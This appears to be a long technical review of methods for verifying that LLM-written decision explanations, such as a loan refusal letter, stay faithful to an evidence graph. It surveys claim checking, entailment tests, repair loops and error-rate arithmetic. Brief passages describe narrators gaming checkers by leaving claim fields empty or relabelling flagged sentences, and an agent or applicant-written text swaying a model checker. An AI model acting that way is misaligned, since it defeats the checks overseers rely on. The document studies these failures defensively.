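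Checking numbers against a single list for the whole graph is a weak test. Gupta's checker accepts a number if it appears anywhere in the evidence, so "your monthly debt payments are 2,400" would pass even though 2,400 is the income. It also always accepts the integers 0 to 3, so "you missed three payments" would pass too. It can also be too strict, rejecting 2400.0 because the list has 2400.00. The software in Sigloch and Benzmüller's *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026), which checks reports on damaged medical devices, avoids that problem for dates. In their example, it treats 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date but flags an identifier that ends in the letter O instead of a zero, an error few human readers would notice.

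A stricter test ties each number to one node. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, has the model write each number together with the identifier of the record it came from. The program that displays the text looks up the record and compares the values. Depending on the policy, the two must match exactly, match after rounding, match after a change of scale (2.4K for 2,400), or fall within a tolerance if the text includes a word such as "about". For rounding to *d* decimal places, with *v̂* for the displayed value and *v\** for the recorded one, the rule is

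$$\text{verified} \iff \text{round}_d(\hat v) = \text{round}_d(v^*)$$

The display program marks the numbers it has verified. Numbers without an identifier still appear, but unmarked. The program adds the mark itself, so a model cannot fake one by writing a tick beside a number.

Solatorio proves that every marked number matches a record under the chosen policy, but a loose policy can allow misleading figures. If another applicant had a ratio of 40.4%, rounding to whole numbers would verify "40%", and the letter would say that a ratio of 40% had exceeded a limit of 40%. A lender should require exact matches for any figure that it compares with a threshold.

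The proof does not cover the words around the number. If the narrator writes "your monthly income is 1,080" and attaches N2, the value gets its mark because it matches N2, even if N2 is labelled as something else. To prevent this, code would also have to compare "monthly income" with the node's label, or insert the label and the value together. Handschuh and colleagues describe a related design in which the model writes a sentence with a gap, code inserts the value, and a rule rejects the sentence if the model has written any digits itself. That rule would not catch numbers written as words, such as "forty per cent".

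### Node types, edges and status fields

Some errors involve no wrong name or number. To catch them, the graph has to record what kind of thing each node is.

Gupta gives each claim a type and requires it to cite evidence of a matching type. A claim that justifies a card's fee, for example, must cite the calculation of when the card pays for itself. Narrators broke these type rules far more often than they invented identifiers. A lender could similarly require every "reason for refusal" to cite a node that N6 depends on, which would catch a narrator that gave the late payment as a reason. But the rule depends on how the narrator labels the claim, and two of Gupta's six claim types have no type rule, so a narrator that labelled the late payment "background" might pass.

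Looking up the edge is more direct. When the prose contains "because", "led to" or "contributed to", a program identifies the stated cause and effect and searches the graph for an edge between them. The second sentence of the faulty letter fails because there is no edge from N5 to N6. The edge must also run from the stated cause to the stated effect. "Your debt payments are 1,080 because your ratio is 45%" fails because the edge runs from the payments to the ratio.

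Once the program has identified the cause and effect in a claim, looking up the link between them is exact. Identifying them is harder, because prose can imply a cause in many ways, such as "given your late payment" or "with a late payment on file, we could not approve this". The designer also has to decide whether a path of several edges counts as support for a claim such as "your income led to the refusal". A claim that one factor "outweighed" another needs an edge that records a comparison. The loan graph has no such edges, so the program should reject all such claims.

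To check authority, the program compares the letter's words with status fields. N6 has the status "provisional" and N4 has the origin "internal rule", so "final" and "law" both fail. The lender can also require certain words, as in a university admissions example from Handschuh and colleagues, where a reply counts only if it contains the decision word. Requiring "provisional" would catch a letter that leaves it out, which a list of forbidden words cannot do. But a simple word search would accept "You are not admitted" as stating an admission, because it contains "admitted". A list of forbidden words is also unlikely to include every phrase like "there is nothing more we can do".

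### Whether the claim follows

None of these lookups reliably catches "unstable", because the graph has no field that the word contradicts. An entailment check should catch it.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied such a check to 14 models that answered 222 questions about guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Code checked that the quotations were genuine, and a language model judged whether they supported the whole claim. On a sample of 70 cases, the judging model's verdicts agreed closely with those of two of the researchers (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of fully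 supported claims, at 78.3%.

Most of that gap came from incomplete quotation. When the judge searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of the model's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. A narrator makes the same mistake if it writes "your ratio of 45% is over our limit (N3)", because the limit is in N4 and the sentence fails a check against N3 alone. The graph has only six nodes, so the lender can recheck a failed claim against all of them and, if it passes, add the missing citation instead of deleting the sentence.

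Zhang and colleagues also classified the 3,145 claims that fell short across all the models. About 87% added a detail that was not in the quotation. Another 9% overstated the strength of a recommendation, such as by changing "should" to "must", and 4% applied it to too many people. Only 12 claims turned an association into a cause. These categories are close to unsupported facts, authority and edges, but the proportions may not hold for decision letters. Each claim received only one label, and guidelines mostly make recommendations, while refusal letters mostly give reasons.

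### Code for exact claims and a model for the rest

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, combine lookups with an entailment check. Their system, Sauron, checks whether an AI agent has completed a task properly, using the agent's log and the files and data it left behind. One model investigates and proposes claims, each with a type and a pointer to its source. The system then handles each claim as follows:

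1. Code fetches whatever the pointer names, and rejects the claim if it finds nothing.
2. If the claim is exact, such as "the stored savings goal is $20,000", code compares it with the stored value.
3. If the claim needs interpretation, such as "the report blames the overspending on one-off purchases", a separate model call receives only the claim and the fetched passage. Its instructions are to reject added facts, causal leaps and unsupported uses of words like "always".
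4. A rejected claim goes back to the investigator with a reason.

Isolating the checker in step 3 should make it less likely to repeat the investigator's assumptions. In the loan case, the checker would receive the claim "your monthly income is unstable" and the evidence "Monthly income: 2,400", but nothing about the refusal that made instability seem plausible.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of task recordings, each pairing a clean recording with one that had a planted fault. It caught 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean recordings. In a separate test on 860 criteria, removing the isolated model check lowered the F1 score from 0.96 to 0.93. Sending exact claims to the model instead of to code made no measurable difference. This suggests that a strong model compares values about as well as code does, although exact claims were fairly rare in that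 test.

Code is still a good way to check exact claims because it gives the same verdict every time and an auditor can read the rule. These results come from checking agents' work, not explanations of decisions, so a lender should not expect the same rates. Sanayei and colleagues warn that an agent can still mislead the checker with text written to sway it. A loan file could also contain text written to sway the checker if applicants can write in the file.

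*EIO-Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter division for evaluating agents, in which a model may decide only what code has not already settled. A claim that only a model has approved remains "unproven". Under this rule, the lender would record which sentences passed an exact test and which passed only because a model accepted them.

Code can also reject a finding that a model has approved. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), one model proposes a finding with a quotation and another audits it. Code then rejects the finding if the two disagree or if the auditor describes the inference as anything other than direct or numerical. Such rules on inference blocked 6% to 15% of proposed findings, depending on the set-up. Quotations must also have at least two words and eight characters, which would stop a narrator from quoting only "Refusal" from N6.

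### Asking the question again

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, test whether the cited text is sufficient for the answer. Suppose a model *L* reads a text *T* and gives the answer *A* to a question *Q*. The researchers then put the same question to the same model with only the cited part, *P*. The citation passes if the new answer is equivalent to the old one:

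$$L(P, Q) \equiv L(T, Q) = A$$

Lin and colleagues asked three models, all now old, to name the sentences behind their answers to five sets of 500 questions about documents. On average, the sentences reproduced the answer in 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. They summarise this as roughly half failing, but the average failure rates range from 26% to 47%.

On the loan graph, one could ask "Why did the lender refuse?" and supply only N3. The model could report the ratio but not the limit, so the answer should change, which would show that N3 is not enough. The test can also find unnecessary citations. If the answer stays the same without a node, the explanation didn't need it. Removing sentences one at a time takes a lot of computation for long documents (over 100 times as much as the original question in one of the researchers' examples), but a graph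 of six nodes needs only six extra calls.

However, getting the same answer twice does not show that the answer follows from the evidence. A model that assumes refused applicants have unstable incomes may say so again when it receives only N1, and the citation would pass. The lender can check for this by asking the question without any nodes. If the model still answers "unstable", the answer comes from its training. An entailment check is a better test of this sentence because it directly tests whether N1 supports the claim.

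### Where the list of claims comes from

Most of these tests need a list of claims. The narrator can record its claims in structured fields as it writes, or a second program can extract them from the finished text.

Declared claims are easy to check because code doesn't have to interpret prose. But the narrator can fail to declare a claim it makes in the text. Gupta's checker passed a claim that mentioned "general purchases", which was not an allowed name, because the narrator had left the fields empty. Training a narrator to satisfy such a checker could make the problem worse, since declaring less is an easy way to pass.

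Claim extraction can cover the whole text, but the extractor can misread it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires that the extracted claims be true if the text is true, that they cover everything verifiable in the text, and that each claim make sense alone while keeping the meaning it had in context.

The second sentence of the faulty letter shows how easily coverage can fail. An extractor might split "A late payment in March contributed to the refusal" into "there was a late payment in March" and "the lender refused the application". The graph supports both claims, so both pass, and the false connection between them is never tested. An extractor for decision letters must therefore list each connection as a separate claim.

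The results of the checks should also not influence which claims the extractor picks out. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, prevent this by running their extractor before any checks.

Handschuh and colleagues describe another use of extraction, the "read-back check". A reader model receives only the finished reply and lists the decision, amounts and dates in it. Rules then compare this list with the facts the reply was meant to state, so the check can catch omissions as well as changes. The reader must be a different model from the writer or use a different prompt, or it may repeat the writer's mistake. In one hackathon project, a reader with 70 billion parameters cut the share of 2,078 instructions with a changed meaning from 4.6% to 0.2%. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the project's files and did not rerun the test.

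A lender can use both lists. Code can search the prose for every number, known name and causal word, and flag any that the declared claims don't cover. This wouldn't catch "unstable", but it would catch many of the simplest omissions with very little computation.

### What to do with a claim that fails

Deleting claims that fail the check can make the rest of the letter misleading or unclear. If the checker wrongly rejects "The refusal is provisional until a person reviews it", deleting that sentence makes the refusal look final. Deleting the lending rule leaves the reader unable to tell why a ratio of 45% matters.

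*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses the second problem by filtering claims using a graph of what each one depends on, so a claim can stay only if its supporting claims stay too. The cut-off comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to keep the error rate on new cases below a chosen level. A follow-up, *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), includes a proof that this bound does not depend on the quality of the graph. But the probability is an average over random draws of the labelled examples and the new case, so it is much less informative about one applicant's letter than about letters in general. The bound also requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones, and they may no longer do so after the lender changes its rules. The 2025 method used GPT-4o to guess what each claim depended on,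 whereas a decision graph already records this.

Sun and colleagues keep weak claims but lower the status of everything that depends on them. Each intermediate claim *c* gets the lowest status among its own test result and the claims *c′* that it rests on:

$$v(c) = \min\left(v_{\text{own}}(c),\ \min_{c' \to c} v(c')\right)$$

The statuses, from worst to best, are refuted, unverified, partial and verified. If the checker cannot verify "your ratio is 45%", then "your ratio is above our limit", which depends on it, can be unverified at best. Code computes the status, and a crashed check or an unreadable reply never counts as support.

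Repair means sending the claim back to the narrator with the error message. Gupta and Sanayei and colleagues both do this. The narrator may change what the checker flagged without fixing the actual fault. After an error message about the late payment, it might relabel the sentence as background and keep the wording, or delete the sentence and add a new unsupported reason elsewhere. The lender therefore has to run every test again on the whole letter.

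Replacing the claim with a template avoids this. "Your monthly income is unstable (N1)" becomes "Your monthly income is 2,400 (N1)". Gupta suggests templates as one fallback when too few claims pass the check. This applies to the faulty letter, because all three sentences should fail and deleting them would leave it empty. A lender that checks free prose will therefore still need templates.

### How small error rates add up

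The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a letter contains ten claims, each claim has a 5% chance of being unsupported, and the checker catches 90% of unsupported claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsupported claim gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05 \times 0.10)^{10} \approx 0.049$$

About 4.9% of letters would still contain at least one unsupported claim, down from 40% without a checker. A lender that sends 100,000 letters a year would therefore send about 4,900 such letters.

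Suppose the checker also wrongly rejects 10% of sound claims. An average letter has 9.5 sound claims, so the checker would wrongly reject 0.95 of them. It correctly rejects only 0.45 claims per letter, so about two thirds of its rejections would be mistakes. An employee reviewing the rejections would mostly see sound claims and might start approving them without much thought.

Adding a second checker with the same error rates, and removing any claim that either checker rejects, would reduce the share of faulty letters to about 0.5% if the checkers' mistakes were independent. But each letter would also lose about 1.8 sound claims. The reduction in faulty letters would be smaller if both checkers tended to miss the same unsupported claims, which seems likely when language models rate those claims as plausible.

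Both figures improve when fewer claims depend on the checker's judgement. If templates and exact tests settle seven of the ten claims without error, only three need the original checker. About 1.5% of letters would then contain an unsupported claim, and each letter would lose about 0.3 sound claims.

### What claim-by-claim tests miss

Even a perfect checker of individual claims would pass this letter:

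> You made a late payment in March (N5). We have provisionally refused your application (N6). Your debt payments are 45% of your income (N3).

Each sentence follows from its node, but most readers would conclude that the late payment caused the refusal. The letter mentions the late payment where readers expect a reason, and it omits both the 40% rule and the fact that the lender did not use the late payment. An edge lookup would not catch this because the letter contains no causal word to trigger it.

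Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, based a test on this weakness. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, split each into events, and shuffled the events. GPT-4o mini then wrote new versions that told the shuffled events as one continuous story. In their example, a man's violence leads to a break-up, after which the woman goes out with someone else. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

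One test measured how often a checker scored a true summary higher than an altered one, where 50% is chance. Four methods that checked sentences or facts separately all scored below 57%. FactScore, which splits text into the smallest facts, scored 50.5% with GPT-4o mini as its judge. The same model scored 64.2% when it judged the whole text at once, the best result of the existing methods tested. Newer models would probably do better with the whole text, but they would help much less if they still received one fact at a time, because each fact in the altered summary is true on its own.

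Zheng and colleagues' checker compares the order of events as well as individual claims, and it improved on the earlier claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. A lender can go further because it knows the letter's purpose. Its code can require N3 and N4 to appear next to the outcome, and keep unused facts such as N5 out of the paragraph that gives the reasons.

Emphasis is harder to check. A letter could spend four sentences on the ratio and mention the coming review in a subordinate clause at the end. The graph records that the refusal is provisional, but not how prominently the letter should say so. The lender would have to decide that separately, for example by requiring a separate sentence about the review directly after the refusal.

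## Controlled experiments with correct evidence

How often a narrator adds something to evidence that is correct depends on the model, the graph and the prompt, so researchers have to measure it. The most informative experiments keep the evidence correct and change one thing, such as whether the narrator receives the graph, how the prompt lays it out, or whether the narrator can revise its text. These experiments can show how the change affected a score, but they rarely show how many false sentences readers would see, because each score covers only some kinds of error.

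### Explaining credit-card choices with and without the graph

Gupta's experiment most resembles the situation of a lender's narrator. An optimiser chose one to three credit cards for each of 50 invented spending profiles under each of three goals, such as cash back or flexible points, which gave 150 cases. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then explained every choice at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness.

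Each model received two prompts. The *grounded* prompt contained the evidence graph, typically 14 to 22 nodes, and lists of every name and number the model could cite. The *ungrounded* prompt contained only the goal, the chosen cards and a few totals. In both conditions the model returned a list of claims, each with a type, a text, and separate fields for the identifiers, names and numbers it used.

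Ordinary code then put each claim through four gates:

1. Every cited identifier is in the graph.
2. Every cited name is on the list of allowed names.
3. Every cited number matches an allowed number character for character.
4. The claim cites the type of node that its own type requires.

Under the fourth rule, a comparison between cards must cite a node that records which card wins a spending category. The user sees only the claims that pass all four gates. If any claim fails, the software can send the model up to ten error messages and ask for a new list, which counts as one repair pass.

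With the grounded prompt, the results were:

| Model | Claims that passed, before repair | After repair | Passing claims per case, before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

The failures after repair were distributed as follows. A claim can fail several gates, so the rows add up to more than the totals.

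| Model | Identifiers | Names | Numbers | Types | All failing claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 43 | 97 | 652 | 672 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 3 | 84 | 753 | 763 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 841 | 841 |

### Why most rejected claims need not be false

Gupta warns that the first table gives the checker's rejection rates, so it doesn't show that a strong model invents half of what it writes. At least 97% of every model's failures involved the type rule, which sets the type of node each kind of claim must cite. The first prompt showed each node's type but didn't state this rule.

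In a smaller run of 27 cases, 138 of the 139 claims that failed the type rule had at least one citation, but none of the required type. For example, 25 of 40 failing claims about fees cited the node that records the winner of a spending category instead of the fee's break-even point. A claim can fail this way and still be true. In the loan letter, "Our limit is 40% (N3)" would be true but would cite the ratio instead of the rule. Still, most raters in a small study agreed with 22 of 25 such rejections, so the rule isn't arbitrary.

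The published counts allow a rough estimate of the failure rates without the type rule. Of the claims each model had produced after repair, at most 144 of GPT-4o mini's about 930 (15%) failed any of the other three gates, compared with at most 87 of Llama's about 1,300 (7%) and one of Claude Sonnet's about 1,840. Some of the number failures were only differences in format.

With the ungrounded prompt, about half of Llama's claims after repair contained a name that was not allowed, compared with 0.2% with the grounded prompt. About a quarter of Claude Sonnet's claims failed the number gate without the graph, compared with a single claim with it. The ungrounded prompt also lacked the lists of exact spellings, so a model could name a real card correctly and still fail. The experiment shows that supplying the graph and the lists together works well, but not how much each contributes.

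GPT-4o mini's results are a reason not to rely on the pass rate alone. Before repair, 26.1% of its claims passed without the graph and 19.7% passed with it. The explanations written without the graph were shorter, so they contained fewer claims that failed, but also fewer that passed (1.29 per case instead of 1.60).

### What one repair pass did

Repair raised GPT-4o mini's pass rate by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 12.5) and Claude Sonnet's by 2.2 points. Llama's gain of 1.2 points could be due to chance. A second round of repair for Claude Sonnet made no detectable difference. Even after repair, none of GPT-4o mini's claims passed in about a quarter of cases, so users in those cases would have received an empty explanation.

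Llama and Claude Sonnet also ended up with fewer passing claims per case. Gupta takes this to mean that the models dropped claims they could not support. Some of the drop may come from the software, which kept whichever of the two lists had fewer failing claims. If the first list had 7 passing claims and 5 failing ones, and the second had 2 passing and 4 failing, the software would keep the second, although it is worse by both of Gupta's main measures. A lender that copies this design should also compare passing claims.

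The parser also skipped malformed claims without counting them. The pass rates therefore cover only the claims it could parse, and nobody can now recover how many it skipped.

### A false claim that passes all four gates

The experiment says even less about the claims that passed. Gupta publishes part of a sample graph with these nodes:

| Node | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ev_1 | Allocation of spending | Chase Freedom Flex, dining, $1,200 |
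| ev_2 | Winner by category | Dining: Chase Freedom Flex |
| ev_3 | Fee break-even | Chase Sapphire Preferred: fee $95, break-even $1,267 |

Suppose a narrator wrote this claim, labelled it a comparison and cited ev_2:

> Chase Sapphire Preferred beats Chase Freedom Flex on dining because its fee is $1,200.

If the fields use the exact strings in the graph, this passes. The identifier exists, both cards and the category are on the list of names, 1,200 is on the list of numbers, and ev_2 has the right type for a comparison. But ev_2 records the opposite winner, the fee is $95, and none of these nodes records the fee as the deciding factor.

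All three errors pass the gates because no gate compares a claim with the content of the node it cites. No gate uses the graph's edges, so deleting them all would not change any verdict. The gates also can't detect unsupported authority, because they don't examine words like "guaranteed".

Leaving fields empty is an even easier way to pass. No type rule applies to an allocation claim with empty fields, so it passes regardless of its text. The pass rate can be higher or lower than the share of true claims, because rejected claims can be true and passing claims can be false.

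Gupta didn't compare the narrators with templates, the comparison a lender would most want. A template that printed one sentence per node could pass every gate by construction, and would give 14 to 22 passing claims per case, compared with fewer than 7 for Claude Sonnet. One of Gupta's examples of a passing claim only lists a card's earnings, credits, fee and net value, which a template could also print.

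### Feedback on faults in the text

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* tested repair on different evidence and found much larger gains. The researchers trained models to predict outcomes such as exam results, strokes and bad credit, and computed SHAP attributions for 100 predictions. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a narrative for each prediction, covering its four most important features. Other models then revised these narratives twice with different kinds of feedback.

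The score covers the rank of each feature, the sign of its effect and its value. For *M* narratives with *n* features each, the accuracy on any one of these is

$$A = \frac{1}{Mn}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}$$

where *a* is 1 if the narrative agrees with the SHAP table or doesn't state the item, and 0 if it disagrees. About 30 of the 100 original narratives contained at least one disagreement. After two revisions, the numbers were:

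| Feedback to the narrator | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the feature and the kind of error | 3 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 23 |
| Gives the correction as well | 8 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Gives the correction and comments on coherence | 25 | 24 | 24 | 41 | 35 |

Three of the five models did much better when the feedback included the correction. Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 could apparently find the correction in the SHAP table, which was still in the prompt. Their slightly higher numbers in the second row may not reflect a real difference. When the researchers read Claude's remaining failures, they found that the checker had misread many narratives that were arguably faithful.

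This may help explain why repair did so little in Gupta's experiment. The error messages identified the type of node that was missing, but not which node to cite. A program with the whole graph could usually find the right node and write "cite ev_2", which would be closer to the second row of the table, but nobody has tested this.

Comments on coherence removed most or all of the benefit. The same model made these comments in a separate step, reading the narrative without regard to the SHAP table. It suggested, for instance, grouping similar factors to make the text flow better, which can put them out of order of importance. This is a reason for lenders to rerun the checks whenever an editor, human or machine, polishes a letter that has already been checked.

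The design probably exaggerates how much feedback helps. The researchers generated four sets of narratives and started from the worst, which left more to correct. They also didn't test having a model rewrite the narratives without feedback, so a newer model might have fixed some errors anyway. Each model extracted the information used to score its own revisions, so the scores in each column of the table rely on a different model's extractions.

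The bigger problem is that the score doesn't count invented reasons. One narrative about a football match was scored as fully faithful although it described 22 fouls as "likely reflecting poor discipline". The SHAP table contains the number of fouls and their effect on the prediction, but nothing about discipline. This is the same kind of addition as "your income is unstable". Vague narratives also score well, because one that uses "many" instead of a number can't get the value wrong. The fall from 30 unfaithful narratives to 3 is therefore good evidence of more accurate copying of ranks, signs and values, but not of fewer invented reasons.

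### The same reasons as a list or as a graph

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested whether describing the connections between facts helps a language model explain a decision when the facts stay the same. They gave GPT-4o the constraints that together ruled out a user's preferred plan, each written as a sentence. One prompt contained only this list, while the other also described which constraints were connected. They compared 65 pairs of explanations for degree plans and 65 for project schedules.

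| | Degree plans: list | Degree plans: graph | Schedules: list | Schedules: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reasons mentioned | 64% | 84% | 69% | 85% |
| Average number of words | 62 | 82 | 85 | 107 |

The gains of 20 and 16 percentage points are both statistically significant. The explanations also got longer, by about a third and a quarter respectively, so the share of reasons covered per word hardly changed. An instruction to write more, or to mention every constraint, might have achieved some of the same gain, but the researchers didn't test that.

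The graph helped more when there were more reasons to mention. GPT-4o could mention them all from the list alone when there were fewer than five, but with five to ten, explanations from the graph mentioned about 30% more of them than explanations from the list. The graph would probably add little to the explanation of a refusal with two direct reasons, like the one in the loan example, but it might help a lot if the refusal depended on eight interacting rules.

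These edges carry less information than those in the loan graph. Two constraints are connected if they involve the same decision variable, such as whether a student takes a programming course in the fourth semester. The edge has no direction and doesn't indicate that one constraint caused or justified the other.

Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that the graph is always connected. If it split into two parts with no shared variables, each part could be satisfied alone, because removing any constraint from the minimal set resolves the conflict. Both parts could then be satisfied together, so the whole set would not conflict, which is a contradiction. A narrator can therefore reach every reason from the user's question by following edges, but it has to infer what each edge means.

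The researchers say the graph also reduced errors, but the comparison measures only completeness, length and readability. An explanation could mention every reason, add two false ones and still score 100% for completeness.

One of their examples shows why the solver should first test the user's alternative. A student asks why a course is not in the third semester, although a plan with that change would be just as good. GPT-4o, given the plan and the course data but no solver result, replied that the change would violate the prerequisites of other subjects. It accepted the assumption in the question and supplied a reason for it. The solver finds no conflict, so the correct answer is that the student can take the course that semester.

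### Building the graph while working out the answer

In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to build its own evidence graph while analysing data. As the model runs code, software records which variables each new value came from. The model uses the command *bind* to attach a sentence to a computed value, and *infer* to derive a new sentence from earlier ones with a stated reason. The final answer is assembled from these sentences. A claim is traceable if following its edges backwards leads to the raw data.

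Their main measure of support, the *grounding rate*, splits an answer into small claims and counts the share that the system's recorded evidence supports. Their model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 87.6%. Ordinary agents scored 78.5% with GPT-5.4, 73.6% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 59.5% with Qwen3-8B, the model the researchers had started from. Their model therefore led the strongest ordinary agent by about 9 points. The researchers give this lead as 14 points, which is the lead over Claude Opus 4.5.

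Part of the gap may arise because an ordinary agent leaves a transcript, in which a true claim can be hard to trace, while the trained model leaves a graph designed for tracing. Even with the graph, about one claim in eight lacked support. The *bind* command makes sure that the value exists, but not that the sentence describes it correctly, so a narrator could bind "your income is unstable" to N1.

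The training experiments are more useful for a designer of narrators:

| Version of the model | Grounding rate | Score on questions about tables |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 87.6% | 73.6 |
| No reinforcement learning | 85.3% | 71.9 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer | 76.5% | 64.6 |
| No training on complete examples | 95.0% | 6.2 |

Rewarding the model only for correct answers made its output less well supported by the evidence. A lender that trained its narrator on customers' ratings might see a similar result, because the ratings would not penalise plausible inventions. The version in the last row had the best grounding rate but was almost useless, so a high grounding rate means little unless the explanation also contains what the reader needs.

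Even the full training has a lenient rule for inferences. A second model checks each one and gives it 1 if it follows and −0.5 if it does not, and the reward is the average. A model that draws no inferences gets 0. If a share *p* of its inferences are sound, drawing them pays off when

$$p - 0.5(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

This part of the reward therefore gives a higher score to a model with almost two thirds of its inferences unsound than to one that draws no inferences. That may be reasonable for exploring data, but unsound inferences in a decision letter need a much heavier penalty.

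### Wording that goes further than the source

None of the experiments covered here gave a model a status such as "provisional" and counted how often the model kept it in the letter it wrote. The closest evidence comes from models' summaries of research, where the model also has to restate a limited conclusion in fewer words.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes:

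- A statement about a certain number or group becomes a statement about a whole category, as when "most of the patients in the trial improved" becomes "patients improve".
- A past result becomes a present one.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

In a loan letter, the first change could turn "our own rule is to refuse above 40%" into "lenders refuse applicants with high debts". This is unsupported authority, because it presents one lender's policy as a general fact. The third change could add the advice "you should pay off your debts before you apply again", which is not in the graph. A change of tense would often be harmless.

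Overall, the odds that a summary of an abstract contained a broad conclusion of this kind were twice the odds for the abstract itself. Summaries by Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts, but the odds for summaries by Llama 3.3 70B were 39 times those for the originals.

Asking for accuracy didn't help. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarized them, 65 summaries contained one with a simple prompt, 75 with a prompt to work step by step, and 80 with a prompt to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models, the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the simple prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test a specific instruction such as "keep every limit on who the result applies to", which might work better.

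The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. A lender should therefore use a low temperature, but this alone won't keep a narrator within its evidence, since the narrators in the credit-card and SHAP experiments ran at 0 and still made errors.

Human summaries suggest that an article can be summarised briefly without overstating its findings. Experts had already summarised the same medical articles for a journal's digest, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

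These figures measure how conclusions are worded, not whether they are false. A broad conclusion can be justified, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether those in the original texts were. For a narrator, though, going beyond the source is an error even when the stronger statement is true.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker or less direct. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" became 22.8% less common in abstracts on machine learning and language processing after language models came into wide use. This was not an experiment, so the field's habits may have changed for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues found overstated recommendations in answers about medical guidelines, which suggests that the fault persists in newer models but does not show how often they drop a qualifier they were given.

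### Whether better models solve the problem

None of the models in these experiments is among the latest, so their error rates should not be taken as current. The credit-card results show that better models make fewer errors when they copy from supplied evidence. *NEURON* reports an extreme case in which a weak model, with 4 billion parameters, sometimes wrote that a heart patient was receiving two drugs when the record showed a 0 for each, although the prompt explained that 0 meant the patient had not received the drug.

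*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports the most favourable result. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about supplied papers on microbes and cancer, and the researchers found no invented or distorted statements in 75 answers from each. Smaller models made a few errors. If the answers were independent, zero errors in 75 would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4% of answers, or 4,000 in 100,000 letters. Gemini 2.5 Pro also left out more information than the other models did.

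*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) reports a far worse result for a newer model. GPT-5.4 wrote autobiographical entries for 60 days of a real person's life. In one condition, it received excerpts from that person's records and was told to use only corroborated material and to admit when it didn't know something. Blind raters failed 83.3% of these entries, compared with 100% of those written without excerpts.

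The difference between the tasks probably matters more than the difference between the models. A paper usually contains the answer to a question about it, but a scene from someone's day needs details that a few excerpts are unlikely to contain, so the model has to leave the scene thin or invent something. A loan letter can resemble either task. Six nodes are enough if the lender asks for the reasons for a refusal, but if it asks for a warm, detailed page about the applicant's finances, most of the page will have to come from outside the graph.

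## Experiments with planted errors and counterintuitive evidence

Suppose the lender in the loan example earns most from heavy borrowers and refuses anyone whose debts take less than 50% of their income. It still refuses the applicant, whose ratio is 45%, but now because the debts are too low. A narrator that copies the graph will give that reason, while one that relies on what refusal letters usually contain will write that the debts are too high. Under the original rule, both would have written the same correct sentence, and no check of the text could have told them apart.

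Researchers test narrators on evidence that contradicts the usual pattern, either by altering the evidence or by choosing surprising real cases. To test checkers, they plant errors in known places and count how many the checker finds.

### Reversed signs

Many of these experiments use SHAP tables, which show how far each input pushed a statistical model's prediction up or down.

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, had four language models write narratives for 60 predictions about football awards, credit risk and exam results. Each prompt contained the four most important inputs, with their SHAP values, actual values and averages. They then repeated the experiment with the order of importance and the signs of all the SHAP values reversed. A reversed table might show that scoring five goals had lowered a team's chance of an award.

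A narrator that copied the reversed table would agree with the original signs almost never. Judging by the models' errors on unaltered tables, the researchers expected about 4% of signs to match the original by mistake. The ranges below cover four runs:

| Model | Order matches the original table | Signs match the original table | Stated values are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1–4% | 29–31% | 98–99% |
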